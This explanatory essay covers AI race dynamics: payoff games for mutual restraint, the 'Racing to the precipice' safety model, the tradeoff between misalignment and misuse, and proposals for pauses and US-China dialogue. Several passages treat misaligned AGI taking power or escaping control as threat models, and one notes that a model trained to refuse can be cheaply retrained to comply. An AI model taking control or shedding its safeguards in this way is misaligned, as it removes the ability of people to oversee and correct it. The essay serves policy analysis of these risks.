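Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage makes racing more dangerous, because rivals might start a preventive war to stop the project. Good security would keep rivals from stealing the project's research to keep up, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

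A developer could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing. It could try to hide its progress, but a project that large would be hard to conceal. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win themselves. In that case the race would be very close, and nobody could stop to test without risking losing.

A close race therefore undermines the hope that a developer could use its lead to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the difficulty with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the level of capability that the developer can handle. Safety research raises that level, and tests show how close the AI is to it. But the tests are of little use to a developer that cannot stop when the AI gets too close.

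If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI systems could do some of the safety work, but their owners would be tempted to use them to get further ahead instead.

Winning might also make the better actor worse, because its leaders could use the AI to seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman think liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive even an American victory, since a race would mean building the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public. That may be too pessimistic, because American courts and voters could restrain a leader early on. But any estimate of how much racing reduces the chance of a bad winner has to include the chance that one's own side becomes one.

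### How much trust it takes to hold back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice as a game between two countries and revise the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows one country's payoffs at each stage.

| Outcome | Case for racing | Adding the dangers of a race | Doubting that the winner could dominate | Adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
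| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two sets of payoffs, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the third, racing is never worse than holding back. Only in the last column is the country better off holding back if its rival does too. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on how much countries could gain by working together, for example by developing safety methods jointly and enforcing common rules.

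Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. But the size determines how much trust a country needs. With the payoffs in the last column, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-three likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, a race by both 1, and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, the chance only has to be above one in nine. Because of a large gap like this between mutual restraint and the other outcomes, they think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

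Fear of a malicious winner raises how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. If losing to the rival is worth −10 instead of 0 in the last column, the country needs to be about 85% sure. But if a race by both countries is also worth −10, because it would probably end in war or loss of control, holding back is better as long as there is any chance that the rival will do the same. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether losing to the rival would be far worse than the race itself.

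### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

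A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The remaining variable is enmity, *e*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when:

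s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is more than 1, teams take full precautions. In another version, every team knows every capability, and the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

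| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity makes disaster more likely in every version, and ignorance is always safest. More teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

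The leading American companies resemble the version in which everyone knows everything, because each can see from public benchmarks how close the others are. Fear of a bad winner can also add a team to the race, as it did with OpenAI, whose founders wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship".

The model leaves out the harm a winner could do with safe AI. If a tyrant's team builds a perfectly safe AI, that does not count as a disaster in the model. Enmity represents how much the other teams would mind its winning, but the percentages in the table do not include the harm to them. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that all teams dislike one another equally and that no team can stay out of the race.

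A small calculation can include the option of staying out. Suppose a decent team must choose whether to compete with one bad team, μ is 0.5, nobody knows any capability, and the bad team would take full precautions if it were alone. If the decent team values its rival's success at 0.25, it should stay out, because competing is worth only about 0.21 to it. If it values its rival's success at 0.1, it should race, because competing is worth about 0.15.

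### When racing would pay

A simpler calculation compares the two dangers directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of a bad winner from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of losing control of AI by five percentage points. Racing is then justified only if a bad winner would be more than half as bad as loss of control, because racing reduces the first risk by twice as much as it increases the second.

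The result depends heavily on the inputs. If racing made the rival hurry too, the chance of a bad winner might fall only to 16%, and a bad winner would then have to be 1.25 times as bad as loss of control for racing to be justified. If racing cut the chance to 10% but added three points to the chance that the better actor's own leaders abused their power, the net reduction would be seven points and the threshold about 71%. For a very careful racer that added only one point of loss-of-control risk, the threshold would be 10%.

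Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control would build it. But the example leaves out an agreement that neither country will build it, which Katzke and Futerman think both would prefer.

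The physicist Arthur Compton made a similar comparison when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the Earth's atmosphere. He thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. Someone who agrees with him, or who expects most dictatorships to fall eventually, would consider a bad winner much less than half as bad as human extinction. Someone who shares Davidson's tentative view that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover could consider a bad winner worse than extinction, although an AI takeover need not mean extinction.

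### Better alignment and bad owners

Racers hope to reduce the danger of losing control by solving alignment along the way. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma in this plan. A misaligned AGI might take power from everyone, but an aligned one would give its owners a tool for doing the same. A would-be dictator would need some alignment to get AGI to carry out a long plan reliably.

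Developers now commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more helpful and better at following instructions. The same training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with enough access can cheaply retrain it to comply. An AGI might be able to resist such misuse by itself. But safety researchers want AI that lets people correct it, and a bad owner could use this to give it new goals.

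Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the result a tradeoff because reducing the danger of misuse does not always increase the danger of losing control, or the reverse. If an AI were aligned with the interests of everyone who could be harmed, its owners could not use it against other people unless they retrained it. A partly aligned AI could also pose both dangers, if it were obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but not enough to stay under control.

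Alignment is still worth pursuing despite the tradeoff. Suppose better research raises the chance of an aligned AGI from 50% to 80%, every misaligned AGI takes over, and one owner in five would abuse an aligned one. The chance of abuse rises from 10% to 16%, but the chance of an AI takeover falls from 50% to 20%, so the combined risk falls from 60% to 36%. If four owners in five would abuse it, the combined risk falls only from 90% to 84%. The size of the benefit therefore depends on who is likely to own the AI.

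Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest measures that could reduce both dangers: independent risk assessments before companies release a system, clear legal liability for the harm it causes, and anything that makes the race less intense. Racing works against all of these, because it gives developers less time for precautions and governments less time to make rules about who may use the AI.

### Proposals to slow down or share control

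A coordinated slowdown is the most direct alternative to racing. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, according to Common Dreams. The statistician Will Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China. He was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and he noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down.

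If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company could take the lead. Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average, but overtaking them would probably take longer than that, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have no new ones to copy. A joint pause would avoid this problem, but each country would need to know that the other was complying.

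Inspections can be hard to agree on because they may reveal military secrets as well as cheating. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to inspect than limits on all AI. Building superintelligence would require the largest data centres, and no economy would depend on it before it existed. But a forbidden project could look like an ordinary data centre from outside. Katzke and Futerman accept that inspection would also become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites.

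Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies, could check more than a satellite can, including what a laboratory was training and whether it was following its own safety rules. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Evaluators should therefore tell rivals about a laboratory's precautions without revealing how advanced its models are. This would be difficult, because the precautions a model needs depend on what it can do. Whoever appointed the evaluators could also learn every laboratory's secrets and pass them to one it favoured.

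The United States and China have started with a much less ambitious step, agreeing in September to a dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying they would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the subject of the talks "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks focus on systems beyond human ability.

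On 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He still expected competition to continue, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sharing tests and warnings could prevent a misunderstanding but does not limit what either country may build. A stronger agreement could create a different danger if the two governments used it to restrict everyone else's AI and keep the best systems for themselves.

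*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four possible futures by their main dangers. One of these dangers is "bad lock-in", which includes a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
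| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements come from Barnett and Scher, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt and expects catastrophe without one. Even so, they do not rate the risk of lock-in under a halt as low. A halt would need inspectors with access to every large data centre and someone with the power to punish cheats. It might last for decades, so that power would have to survive many changes of government without passing to someone who would abuse it. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to stop AI development first, even if those governments disagree about when to use it.

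A joint international project would go further than a halt by having countries build superintelligence together. Katzke and Futerman list it among the more ambitious proposals for cooperation. It would end the race between its members, but whoever ran it would have no competitor to restrain them. Each member could have a veto over how the project used its AI, which might have answered Stalin's objection to the Baruch Plan. A veto would not protect countries outside the project, and it would be useless if one member seized the computers. Under a halt, inspectors who abused their power would at least have no superintelligence to use.
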